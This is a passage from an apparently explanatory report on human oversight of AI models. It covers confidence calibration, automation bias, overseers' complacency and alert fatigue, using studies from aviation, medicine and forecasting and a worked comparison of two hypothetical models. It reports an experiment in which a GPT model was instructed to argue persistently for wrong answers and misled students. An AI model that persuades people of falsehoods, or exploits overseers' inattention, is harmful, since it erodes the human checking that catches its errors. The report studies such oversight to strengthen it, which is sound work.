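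On average, people started with b = 0.60 and w = 0.69, so they believed an answer given with 50% confidence had about a 65% chance of being right, and one given with 90% confidence about an 89% chance. If the AI then made a mistake at 90% confidence, the average learning rates for the overconfident pattern would lower their belief in the next 90% answer to about 82% and in the next 50% answer to about 55%. After 50 trials, baseline trust had fallen from 0.62 to −1.9 for the overconfident AI and risen from 0.57 to 2.5 for the underconfident one.

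The model predicts 75% of individual judgements. For people who failed with the reversed pattern, its estimate of their sensitivity to the AI's confidence ended up close to zero, which suggests that they had stopped using that confidence but had not learned to read it backwards.

The experiment made learning easy, partly because the AI's confidence separated its right and wrong answers almost perfectly, with an AUC above 0.99. Someone who knew the pattern could have judged whether the AI was right with 97% accuracy. By the same formula, they could reach at most about 74% with an AUC of 0.82, the average that Grimbly measured in English. Feedback on a model like that would also be much noisier, because confident answers would often be wrong and doubtful ones would often be right.

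With the overconfident AI, participants also only had to find one cut-off, between 70% and 80% confidence, rather than learn what each confidence level meant. The researchers' settings imply that this AI was right about 1% of the time at 60% confidence, 26% at 70% and 95% at 80%. The standard pattern wasn't calibrated in the usual sense either, since answers with 60% confidence were right about 96% of the time. An overseer who has to learn that 90% confidence means 70% accuracy faces a subtler problem, especially if the threshold for accepting an answer lies between the two.

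The AI's frequent mistakes also helped, because they gave people many examples to learn from. The pattern stayed the same throughout the session, and people saw the correct answer at the end of every trial.

### Learning without feedback

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found that feedback made a large difference. Psychology students answered two-choice questions on physics, logic, probability and facts, then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time with some students and for the wrong answer every time with others. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the student.

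The table shows how often the AI changed the student's mind in that fifth conversation. In the early experiments, the student felt unsure about the last question. In the later experiment, the student had answered it correctly with about 95% confidence, and the AI argued for the wrong answer.

| Last question | Feedback, AI right so far | Feedback, AI wrong so far | No feedback, AI right so far | No feedback, AI wrong so far |
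|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student unsure | 95% | 61% | 90% | 89% |
| Student confidently right | 67% | 21% | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, four wrong answers in a row did not reduce the AI's influence. The difference in the bottom row (48% for the unreliable AI and 38% for the reliable one) could be due to chance. In the experiment with unsure students and no feedback, those who had the unreliable AI afterwards rated it as wrong more often than the reliable one, but they had followed it just as readily.

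Feedback also led students to give up correct answers. The 67% in the bottom row had been confident and right, but gave up their answer because an AI with a perfect record argued against it. They had learned how accurate the AI had been overall, but couldn't tell from that record when it would fail. Jones and colleagues varied only the AI's track record, so their results don't show whether people could have learned what separate confidence levels mean. Learning that would probably take more than four conversations.

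In *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018), Pescetelli and Yeung found that people doing a perceptual task could tell more accurate and better calibrated advisers from worse ones, even without being told the right answers. Agreement and confidence both tend to go with accuracy, so an adviser who often agrees with a person's own confident judgements is probably a good one.

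This method depends on the person having good judgement. Jones and colleagues removed the clue by choosing the opening questions so that each student got half of them wrong and agreed with the AI on half. They suggest this may explain the different result. The AI could also defend a wrong answer with fluent arguments, which a numerical estimate can't do. An overseer who knows less than the model is more like those students than like someone who can check advice against their own knowledge.

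### The overseer's own calibration

Even if an overseer reads a model's confidence correctly, they must compare it with their own chance of being right, and better calibration of the model can't correct a mistaken estimate of that chance. Someone who is right 65% of the time but thinks they are right 76% of the time will reject advice that has a 70% chance of being right, and will lose accuracy by doing so.

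In *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI* (2024), Caplin, Deming and colleagues asked 732 people to estimate the probability that the person in each of 160 photographs was over 21. For half of the photographs, 493 of the participants also saw a calibrated AI's prediction. The researchers told them that the AI was better than the average person but worse than the best. Nobody received feedback.

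The AI raised people's accuracy by 6.9 percentage points, from about 65.5%. Among people with the same ability, those whose calibration was one standard deviation better gained about 1.4 points more. The estimated gain was largest, at nearly 10 points, for people with low ability who knew it, and was less than 3 points for people with high ability and poor calibration.

About 80% of participants were overconfident, and average confidence was 10.6 points higher than average accuracy. In the group with the AI, 68% did worse than they would have by copying its recommendations. More confident people did worse mainly when the AI was right, and less confident people mainly when it was wrong. The researchers randomly assigned the AI but not the participants' calibration, so some other trait of well-calibrated people could explain part of their advantage. Controlling for scores on a reasoning test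 made little difference.

An AI's confidence can disturb this self-knowledge. In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 270 people to predict whether individuals described in census data earned more than $50,000. Participants made 40 predictions alone, then 40 with an AI, then 40 more alone. The AI was right 80% of the time, compared with about 64% for people without it, and its average confidence was 80.4%.

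While people worked with the AI, their average confidence in their own predictions moved closer to the AI's, and it stayed closer after the AI was gone. Their accuracy didn't improve. In the second stage, 201 of the 270 people were overconfident but still less confident than the AI, so moving closer to its confidence made their calibration worse. More accurate people were slightly more confident at the start, but this link disappeared once the AI was involved.

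The drift was the same whether the AI gave advice, shared the decision or made it while the person watched. It was weaker when people learned after each prediction whether they were right. With this feedback, their confidence after the AI was removed was no longer significantly closer to the AI's than it had been at the start. Li and colleagues had no control group without an AI, so practice may account for some of the change.

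An accurate, calibrated model could therefore make its overseer less calibrated, because the overseer adopts a level of confidence that is justified for the model but too high for the overseer. A weaker model might have less of this effect if its average confidence is lower. Model W's confidence averages 80% and Model S's averages 95%. Nobody has tested this effect with two such models.

### Helping with a decision or teaching for later

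The same drift can be useful if the AI's confidence suits the person. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration*, 300 novices judged the probability that white blood cells in photographs were blasts, immature cells that can be a sign of cancer. They judged 100 cells and saw the true answer after each one, then judged another 100 and saw the prediction of a classifier that was right about 94% of the time. They then took a final test of 180 judgements without feedback or AI.

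The three groups differed only in whether they saw the original probabilities, recalibrated probabilities or labels without probabilities. The original probabilities were underconfident because the developers had trained the classifier on human estimates. The recalibrated probabilities were above 90% or below 10% for more than four in five cells.

At the start, participants classified about 70% of the cells correctly, but almost half of their estimates were at most 10% or at least 90%. The calibration score, K, improved from 0.063 to 0.041 in the group that saw the cautious probabilities and hardly changed in the other two groups. Near-certainty is reasonable for a classifier with 94% accuracy but not for a novice with 70% accuracy, so the cautious probabilities happened to show a level of doubt that suited the participants who saw them.

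Accuracy rose by about three or four points in all three groups, with no clear difference between them, so people hadn't learned from the cautious display which cells to doubt more.

People also remained overconfident after the 100 cells with feedback, and the paper cites earlier studies in which feedback on outcomes failed to improve calibration. In *Learning to Trust*, by contrast, people quickly corrected an AI's confidence. Overseers who learn from feedback to discount an AI's confidence may therefore still not learn to reduce their own.

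A confidence display that teaches users well can still lead to worse decisions on the current case. Suppose a developer showed Model W's 98% as 85% to make users more cautious. An overseer with a penalty of β = 4 has a threshold of 90%, so they would check every answer and get 0.50 per case instead of 0.74. The lesson might be worth that loss for a trainee who will later work alone, but a reviewer handling real cases needs the accurate figure.

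*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* recommends keeping the model's calibrated probability available separately and openly labelling any version altered for teaching. The evidence comes from one session with novices and one classifier, so it isn't known how long the improvement lasts or whether experts would benefit.

### Accuracy on similar cases

An overseer who can't learn a model's habits from experience could instead consult a summary of its record. Gurney, Behzad and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond Confidence Scores* that, in a study of 272 people, showing how accurate the AI had been on similar past cases improved decisions, but stating its overall accuracy didn't.

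*Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) describes what appears to be the same experiment in detail. Participants predicted whether people in California earned more than $80,000, with an AI that was right 80% of the time. To find similar cases, the researchers trained a decision tree to predict the AI's mistakes and used it to sort the Californians into groups. The display then showed the AI's accuracy for the group that each person belonged to.

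| What participants saw | Share of right decisions |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| AI answer only | 79.0% |
| With overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| With confidence | 82.5% |
| With accuracy on similar cases | 81.5% |

Only people shown the confidence or similar-case displays did significantly better than people without AI. Ordinary confidence scores helped at least as much as the AI's accuracy on similar cases, so the experiment supports giving people information about each case but doesn't show that one kind is better.

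Both displays also led people to follow the AI's wrong answers more often when the figure shown was high, compared with people who saw the answer alone. When the figure was low, they followed wrong answers less often. With a high figure, the odds of following a wrong answer were 2.8 times as high for confidence and 1.9 times as high for similar-case accuracy, though the difference between the two displays could be due to chance. The researchers had chosen cases in which the two figures were either both high or both low, so the experiment could not test whether similar-case accuracy helps people spot misplaced confidence, which is where it would be most useful.

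In principle, such a record could help an overseer separate Model S's likely errors from its likely successes, which learning its confidence can't do. S's stated confidence never changes, but the type of case adds new information. Suppose S's past results show that it is right in 98% of 600 familiar cases and 78% of 400 unusual ones, or 900 of 1,000 overall. With β = 4, an overseer could accept the familiar cases and check the rest, for a payoff of 0.74 per case. That is the same as Model W's payoff and well above the 0.50 from S without the record. However, someone has to find a grouping that predicts the errors, and the tree in Behzad and colleagues' study correctly predicted whether the AI had made a mistake only 66% of the time.

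### Which overseers get useful feedback

Some overseers get feedback almost as good as the feedback in the experiments. A programmer can run tests on a model's code within minutes, and a clerk can compare the figures a model extracted with the original document. A forecaster of electricity demand knows the right answer the next day. People in jobs like these would probably learn that a model is overconfident, provided its confidence tends to be higher for good answers than for bad ones.

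Many other settings lack this feedback. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) describes an experiment that withheld feedback because professionals often get none or get it very late. Jones and colleagues point out that the results of financial, dietary or career advice take time to appear. The outcome of a job application or business decision also depends on much besides the advice, and some historical, personal and political questions never get a definite answer. When feedback is scarce, people fall back on rules of thumb. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) cites work by Lu and Yin in which these rules led people to rely on models both too much and too little.

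People can learn the wrong lesson from late feedback. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, Parakh and Feigh (2026) had 26 people play a naval strategy game with one AI adviser for attack and another for defence. Each game took up to seven minutes, with a decision every minute. After a bad result, players often blamed the wrong adviser and changed decisions that had little to do with the failure. The study was small, but an overseer who works with several models and waits months for results has a much harder problem.

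Even with prompt feedback, an overseer may see too few errors to learn from when a model rarely makes mistakes. Model W averages one error per 50 answers at 98% confidence. If those answers were right only 95% of the time, a batch of 50 would still contain no more than one error 28% of the time. An overseer couldn't reliably notice the difference from a few dozen cases, although it matters to anyone whose threshold lies between 95% and 98%. A new version of the model can also make what the overseer has learned out of date.

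An organisation can improve on an individual overseer's memory by recording outcomes from all its overseers, including a random sample of the answers they accepted without checking. It can then recalibrate the model's confidence statistically or publish the model's accuracy by type of case. If nobody establishes the right answers, overseers have to rely on calibration that the developer measured on other cases.

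## Automation-bias research: how accurate machines weaken checking

An overseer can learn about a model only by checking its answers, and has little reason to check one that is nearly always right. Psychologists who study pilots and doctors call the resulting drop in monitoring "complacency." It is closely related to automation bias, which means following a machine's wrong advice or missing a problem because the machine raised no alarm.

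The experiments give only limited support to the idea that a weaker model might be safer because overseers grow careless with an accurate one. If the idea were right, it would be a reason to choose Model W even if its confidence were useless.

### Why people stop looking

People with several tasks tend to give less attention to one that a machine does well. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, found complacency in experts as well as beginners and reported that simple practice doesn't remove it.

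People seem to overlook an automated system's failures only when other tasks compete for their attention. In an experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), volunteers steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while an automated system watched the engines. They often overlooked the system's failures, but they detected failures efficiently when watching the engines was their only task.

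The psychologist Linda Skitka has also suggested social causes, according to Aviation Today (2000). People put in less effort when they share responsibility, even with a computer, and they may treat the computer as an authority that knows more than they do.

### The flight simulator experiments

Skitka published the best-known experiment with Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in 1999, and Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the details. Eighty students each completed eight short flights on a simple simulator. They kept a marker on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map, and had to press the right button in response to each of 100 events.

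Half of the students had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. It failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions for six others. The researchers had told these students that the aid could fail but that the gauges and map were always accurate.

| Average per student | Without the aid | With the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, of the 6 that the aid failed to announce | 0.18 (3%) | 2.44 (41%) |
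| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | none given | 3.92 (65%) |
| Right responses to the other 88 events | 71.85 | 83.03 |
| Right responses to all 100 events | 83.68 | 88.67 |

Students with the aid did much worse when it failed, but they made fewer errors overall, about 11 per 100 events compared with 16 for students without it. Out of every 100 events, they gave about 11 more right responses on the 88 that the aid handled correctly, and about six fewer on the other 12.

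On average, the students thought the aid gave the right instruction 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. They could therefore rely on it too much at particular moments even though they underestimated its overall accuracy. Telling overseers that a model is less accurate than it seems may not be enough to make them check.

Skitka then tested remedies on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs with a similar aid. Three made no significant difference: adding a second person, showing the word "Verify" beside each instruction, and telling students during training that they must check. Students who were taught about automation bias followed, on average, 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events.

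Professional pilots made similar mistakes. Aviation Today describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which a warning system falsely reported an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots of five other signs of a fire. Nearly all the pilots shut down an engine anyway, although they said afterwards that the warning alone would not have justified doing so.

Across 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation, more automation generally went with better performance in normal operation (an average rank correlation of +0.51) but worse performance when the automation broke down and people had to take over (−0.34). The contrast was greatest between systems that only analysed information and systems that also chose an action. This suggests that a medical model that recommends a treatment carries more risk than one that only summarises the patient's symptoms.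 However, a total breakdown is usually easier to notice than a single wrong answer.

### How weak an aid can be

An aid can also be so unreliable that people do better without it. Wickens and Dixon (2007) estimated the accuracy below which this happens, using 35 comparisons from 16 studies. They scored each comparison by whether people did significantly better or worse with the aid than without it, then fitted a line relating the scores to the aid's accuracy. The line crossed zero at 70% accuracy, with a 95% confidence interval of 63% to 77%.

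Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, repeated the analysis for the US Federal Aviation Administration, which wanted to know how accurate a warning system for air traffic controllers had to be. They used the size of each effect instead of its statistical significance, with 34 comparisons from 12 studies. Their fitted line was

effect of the aid = 7.11 × accuracy − 4.64

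where the effect is in standard deviations. This crosses zero at 65%, but the confidence interval runs from 39% to 72%. Accuracy explained only about a quarter of the variation in effects. Only two of the studies found any harm from an aid, and both came from one research group using similar tasks. Without those two, Rein and colleagues could not have estimated a floor at all.

A bad aid can do harm because people may keep depending on it. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect* automation notes that this may happen when an aid's accuracy falls below about 75%, even if people would do better without it.

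No single figure can suit every task, though. An aid that is right 65% of the time could help someone who would be right 40% of the time alone and harm someone who would be right 90% of the time. The figure also depends on whether the aid's confidence is informative, since informative confidence let Li and Steyvers' participants benefit from an assistant that was right only 55% of the time.

For a model like W, the floor therefore matters most for the answers that people are likely to follow. W's overall accuracy of 80% is above both estimates of the floor, but its 400 doubtful answers are right only 53% of the time. An overseer who keeps relying on those answers might do better without them. The developer could avoid this by withholding them and showing only that W's confidence is low, so that the overseer works out the answer.

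### Doctors who received wrong advice

In medicine, evidence of automation bias predates language models. In *Automation Bias*, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012) reviewed 74 studies, mostly from health care. In the few studies whose results they could combine, wrong advice from a decision-support system raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of automated heart readings that wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and 10% of cases led to unnecessary drug treatment.

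A mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) found much larger effects. According to *Augmentation or erosion* (2026), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly, right suggestion | Rated correctly, wrong suggestion |
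|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced readers got fewer than half of the mammograms right when the suggestion was wrong. These figures don't show how readers would have done with no suggestion, so they overstate the harm if correct suggestions raised the scores in the middle column. They are also hard to apply to a hospital because of the system's high error rate. A hospital's system might be wrong much less often, and its readers might be even less watchful.

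*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) describes a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training in using AI. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

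Reviewers who didn't know which group a physician was in scored the diagnostic reasoning. The average score was 84.9% for physicians given error-free recommendations and 73.3% for those given the altered set. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the gap came entirely from the three altered cases, scores on those cases were about 28 points lower. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice was probably larger.

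That trial compared wrong advice with right advice. A simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals, which *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026) cites, also measured their accuracy without AI. Right advice greatly improved their accuracy, while wrong advice made them less accurate than they were without AI. According to the review, people also defer to a machine more when its output is harder to check.

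Professionals can also give a machine too little weight. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) tested radiologists with and without AI predictions and found that the predictions did not consistently improve diagnoses. The radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight relative to their own. They also treated the AI's information and their own as independent, although both came partly from the same image, so agreement made them more confident than it should have. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, it is usually better to give a case to either the radiologist or the AI than to both.

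*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) cites a trial in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, though the model performed well on its own. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* argues that, with highly accurate systems, overriding correct advice is now a bigger problem than accepting wrong advice.

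Wholesale copying may also be rarer in clinics than in experiments. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026) reports a trial with real patients that compared physicians' notes from consultations with and without a chatbot's help. A classifier could hardly distinguish the two sets, and diagnosis, tests and treatment did not differ significantly. But the notes could also be similar because physicians ignored the chatbot, and the comparison doesn't show what they did when it was wrong.

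### Whether a weaker model keeps overseers alert

People seem to catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* warns that making a prescribing aid more accurate may reduce the total number of errors but leave clinicians less able to notice when it fails. Skitka's data hint at the same effect. Students who thought the aid gave more wrong instructions missed fewer events and followed fewer of the wrong ones (correlations of −0.35 and −0.44). But the cause could run the other way, since students who checked more would have noticed more wrong instructions.

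Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh found that people noticed many more failures when a system's reliability alternated between high and low than when it stayed the same. People may soon get used to a steady error rate, even a fairly high one, so a weaker model may not keep its overseers watching.

Suppose, though, that a weaker model does make its overseer more alert. The number of errors that remain is

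errors left = errors made × share that the overseer misses

Model S makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases. If its overseer catches 40% of them, 60 remain. A weaker model that gives no useful confidence estimates is right 80% of the time, so it makes 200 errors. If its more alert overseer catches 60% of them, 80 remain. That overseer catches three times as many errors, 120 rather than 40, but fewer errors remain with Model S.

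The overseer of the weaker model would have to catch 70% of its errors to do as well as S. If a model makes twice as many errors, its overseer must miss half as large a share of them to let the same number through. Halving that share would be hard. When Skitka taught students about automation bias, the share of wrong instructions they followed fell by only a third, from 64% to 43%.

The stronger model's errors might be harder to spot or more harmful, which would reduce its advantage. A drawback of the weaker model is that its overseer, being more alert, spends more time checking.

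The case for Model W is stronger than this because its confidence shows the overseer which answers to check. Suppose an overseer has time to check 400 answers in 1,000. Model S has the same confidence in every answer, so the overseer picks 400 at random, and these contain about 40 of the 100 errors. With Model W, the overseer checks the 400 answers at 53% confidence, which contain 188 of the 200 errors. The table shows how many errors remain if the overseer catches different shares of those in the checked answers.

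| Share of errors caught in checked answers | Errors left with S | Errors left with W |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 86 | 134 |
| 50% | 80 | 106 |
| 80% | 68 | 50 |
| 100% | 60 | 12 |

Model W leaves fewer errors than model S only if the overseer catches more than about 68% of the errors in the answers they check. An overseer who usually agrees with the answers they check would do better with S, even though W's confidence levels identify nearly all of its wrong answers.

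Some of the people in these experiments would have fallen short of 68%. Skitka's students rejected 35% of the aid's wrong instructions, and the most experienced mammogram readers rated 45.5% of cases correctly when the suggestion was wrong. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* also reports that people sometimes open the information that would expose an error and still miss the error.

But W's overseer might check more carefully than they did, because 53% confidence is a warning. In Fregosi and colleagues' puzzle experiment, people were much less likely to give up a right answer when the wrong advice came with low confidence. An overseer could also solve the doubtful cases before seeing the model's answer. This takes longer than checking an answer for mistakes, but it prevents the model's answer from influencing the overseer's first judgement.

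### Adding a confidence signal

Many of the aids in automation-bias research didn't report their confidence, so like Model S, they offered no clue about which answers were wrong. The results therefore can't show whether people would accept wrong advice as readily from a model that marked it as doubtful, which makes them weak evidence against Model W.

People don't necessarily use the confidence a machine states. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, participants judged whether a signal was present, using an aid that gave its own judgement and an estimate of its certainty. The aid would be about 93% accurate if signals were present half the time and it favoured neither answer. But participants largely underused it, and did little better with it than predicted by the least efficient ways of combining two opinions. Pairs of people combined their judgements much more efficiently.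 In-Mind suggests that people struggle to combine percentages with their own judgement, and that labels such as "low", "medium" and "high" might work better.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) report a more encouraging result in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Their trial gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with deliberate errors in three of them. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and an accuracy rating for each recommendation, color-coded green, amber or red. The group with the ratings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

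Both groups used the same model, with the same errors, so the gain came from the added information rather than from a change in the model's accuracy. The trial doesn't separate the effects of the case ratings and the benchmark figure. Behzad and colleagues' income-prediction experiment, in which overall accuracy alone did not significantly help, suggests that the case ratings mattered more.

Qazi and colleagues produced the ratings by averaging the judgements of three language models from different families, rather than using ChatGPT's own stated confidence. An overseer of Model S might be able to do the same and get useful warnings about individual answers without giving up S's higher accuracy. How well this works outside a trial depends on whether the other models can recognise S's natural mistakes. Deliberately inserted errors may be easier for them to spot than errors they would have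 made themselves.

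## When underconfidence is costly

An underconfident model leads its overseer to check answers they could safely have accepted. Like other miscalibration, underconfidence does harm only if it changes what the overseer does.

### When a lower figure changes the decision

Suppose a developer makes Model W more cautious, so that it states 90% confidence instead of 98% in its 600 best answers. Those answers are still right 98% of the time. As before, the overseer never makes a mistake when checking, and each check costs 0.5.

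If the error penalty β is 1, the acceptance threshold is 75%. The overseer accepts the 600 answers at either level of confidence, so underconfidence does no harm, as in Hu and Wu's umbrella example. If β is 9, the threshold is 95%, and the overseer checks all 1,000 answers. The payoff per case then falls from 0.68 to 0.50, which is what the overseer would get without a model.

For each answer that the overseer checks but should have accepted, the loss is the payoff from accepting minus the payoff from checking:

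loss = (1 + β) × (success rate − threshold)

With β = 9, this is 10 × (0.98 − 0.95) = 0.30 for each of W's best answers. They make up 60% of cases, so the average loss is 0.18.

An overseer loses more from underconfidence when the model is stronger. If a model is right in 99% of cases but always states 90% confidence, an overseer with β = 9 gets 0.50 per case from it instead of 0.90. The table shows the average loss from underconfidence for both models.

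| Penalty β | Threshold | Loss with W | Loss with the 99% model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 90% | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 92% | 0.23 | 0.44 |
| 9 | 95% | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| 24 | 98% | 0 | 0.25 |
| 49 | 99% | 0 | 0 |

Underconfidence causes a loss when higher stakes push the threshold for accepting an answer above 90%. If the stakes keep rising, the loss shrinks, because even an accurate confidence figure would barely justify accepting the answer. The stronger model loses more than W at every penalty where underconfidence matters, and it still loses at penalties where W no longer does.

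If the overseer is less reliable than the model, needless checks replace some right answers with wrong ones, so the loss grows steadily with the stakes. For example, if the overseer is right 95% of the time when working alone, then with the 99% model and β = 19, accepting every answer is worth 0.80 per case and checking every answer −0.50, a loss of 1.30. With β = 49, the loss is 2.50.

### Right advice that people reject

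When an AI expresses low confidence, people may just keep their own answer instead of working harder. In the puzzle experiment by Fregosi and colleagues, the simulated AI sometimes gave the right answer to a person who had first answered wrongly. The odds that people rejected this correct advice were 5.96 when the AI expressed low confidence, 1.44 at medium confidence and 0.53 at high confidence, so they mostly followed it only when the AI expressed high confidence.

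Low confidence did protect people from wrong advice, but medium confidence protected them at least as well. The automation bias ratio was 0.07 with medium confidence and 0.14 with low confidence. Some caution was useful in this experiment, but more caution mainly led people to reject good advice. Differences between the puzzles may again explain part of the pattern.

### Underconfident intelligence forecasts

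Human experts can also be too cautious. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) examined 1,514 forecasts by 15 analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa for the Canadian government. The analysts gave each forecast a probability out of ten. For example, one forecast gave a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would decide to start an offensive war within six months. Other experts later established what had happened.

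The forecasts were very good. About 94% were on the right side of 50%, and the AUC was 0.94. But the probabilities were too close to 50%, by an average of 7.6 percentage points. The median gap was 10.6 points for harder questions and 4.4 for easier ones. It was 7.1 points for questions that mattered more to policy and 4.4 for the rest.

People are usually overconfident on hard questions, so the researchers suspect that a professional norm of caution made the analysts underconfident. The analysts had to defend their forecasts to managers and sceptical clients, and they knew how a mistake on an important question could harm them.

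Mandel and Barnes then recalibrated the forecasts with a formula that makes each one more extreme. If the original probability is f, the new one is

f^a / (f^a + (1 − f)^a)

Setting a to 1 leaves the forecasts unchanged. The best fit was a = 2.2, which turns 75% into about 92% and 25% into about 8%. This reduced the typical gap between forecast and outcome from 12.7 percentage points to 4.2. A simpler version, which moved each forecast to another step on the analysts' own scale, narrowed the gap almost as much, to 4.6 points. But it turned 9 out of 10 into 10 out of 10, which could mislead anyone who acts only when nearly certain.

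The researchers tuned the formula on the same forecasts they used to measure the improvement, so it might work less well on new ones. They advise other organisations to study their own record before making their forecasts more extreme. They also warn that clients who already read an agency's forecasts as too timid might keep adjusting them after the agency has corrected them.

The study doesn't measure any harm from the caution, because the finished reports left out the numbers and the researchers didn't track the decisions that followed. The threshold calculation suggests that caution would matter when it keeps a forecast below the level at which someone would act. A minister who acts only when an event is at least 80% likely would wait after a forecast of 75%, even if events given that forecast happen 92% of the time, while a minister who acts at 60% would lose nothing because both figures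 are above that threshold.

Mandel and Barnes call underconfidence "the lesser of two evils", partly because organisations can correct it. An AI model's underconfidence may be especially easy to correct. An overseer who keeps checking the answers W gives with 90% confidence will find that about 98% of them are right, and can start accepting them. Overconfidence is harder to detect, because the overseer accepts the answers without finding out which were wrong.

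### Checking time spent on safe answers

Until someone makes that correction, the overseer wastes time on needless checks. Suppose the overseer has β = 9 and time to check 400 of 1,000 answers. The cautious version of W gives every answer a confidence below the threshold. An overseer who starts with the least confident answers still checks the 400 that are right 53% of the time, which contain 188 of the 200 errors, so the underconfidence does no harm. An overseer who treats all answers below 95% as equally in need of checking, and checks them in the order they arrive, would reach only about 80 errors, leaving about 120 in the unchecked answers instead of 12.

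An overseer with no fixed limit could check everything, but it would take longer. Checking W's 600 best answers at ten minutes each would take 100 hours and reveal 12 errors. Decisions that depend on those answers would have to wait.

The overseer would also find errors less often. Checks reveal an error 47% of the time with the calibrated version of W, 20% with the cautious version, and 1% with the underconfident model that is right 99% of the time. An overseer who finds errors that rarely may stop checking closely.

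### Alarms that people ignore or switch off

Hospitals have long had this problem with software that warns doctors about drug interactions and allergies. The software produces so many unnecessary alerts that override rates can exceed 90%. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) warns that overriding can become a habit, which leads clinicians to miss alerts that could have prevented harm.

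In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) studied 112 clinicians at a network of health centres in and around New York. Over three and a half years, they received almost 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,203 drug alerts. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts.

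Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional one they received per visit, and 10% less likely for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. But responses to newly introduced reminders didn't decline over the following months. This suggests that the number of alerts competing for attention matters more than how long people have been seeing them. The study compared clinicians who may have differed in other ways, and ignoring an alert is often the right decision.

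People may keep responding to the most serious alarms even when there are many others. *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) reports that monitors in three Swedish emergency departments produced 396,011 alarms in two months, about 85% of them for technical problems such as a loose sensor. Staff typically confirmed high-severity alarms in 11 seconds and low-severity ones in 132 seconds. Five more alarms per hour were associated with a delay of about one second in confirming low-severity alarms, while the same delay for high-severity alarms was associated with 128 more per hour. Staff could tell the severity levels apart by sound, much as an overseer can tell 53% confidence from 90%. Still, one nurse compared the constant false alarms to "the boy who cried wolf".

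People may switch off a warning that sounds too often. In 1997 a Korean Air jet crashed into a hill while approaching Guam, killing 228 of the 254 people on board. According to *Boeing 747-300*, an account of the accident by the US aviation regulator, the FAA, the airport's radar had a system that warned controllers when an aircraft was too low. The FAA had restricted the system to a band one mile wide, more than 50 miles from the radar, because it produced so many nuisance alerts. Investigators concluded that the full system would have given the controller 64 seconds' warning. They listed the restriction as a contributing factor, though the main cause was the crew's handling of the approach.

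False alarms have been common in air traffic control. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) estimated that, in US centres that handle aircraft between airports, 62% of warnings about conflicts between aircraft and 91% of low-altitude warnings were nuisance alerts. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024) reported that experts classified as false 313 of 315 conflict alerts over 11 months in one West African airspace.

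Yet false alarms don't always make people careless. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined radar records around 497 conflict alerts at five US facilities. Of these alerts, 47% were false, but controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no more likely to ignore true ones or respond to them late. Controllers can watch the aircraft on radar, so they don't have to rely on the alerts, and they often acted before one sounded. An overseer with no independent view of the task would have less protection against unreliable warnings.

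### Approval fatigue

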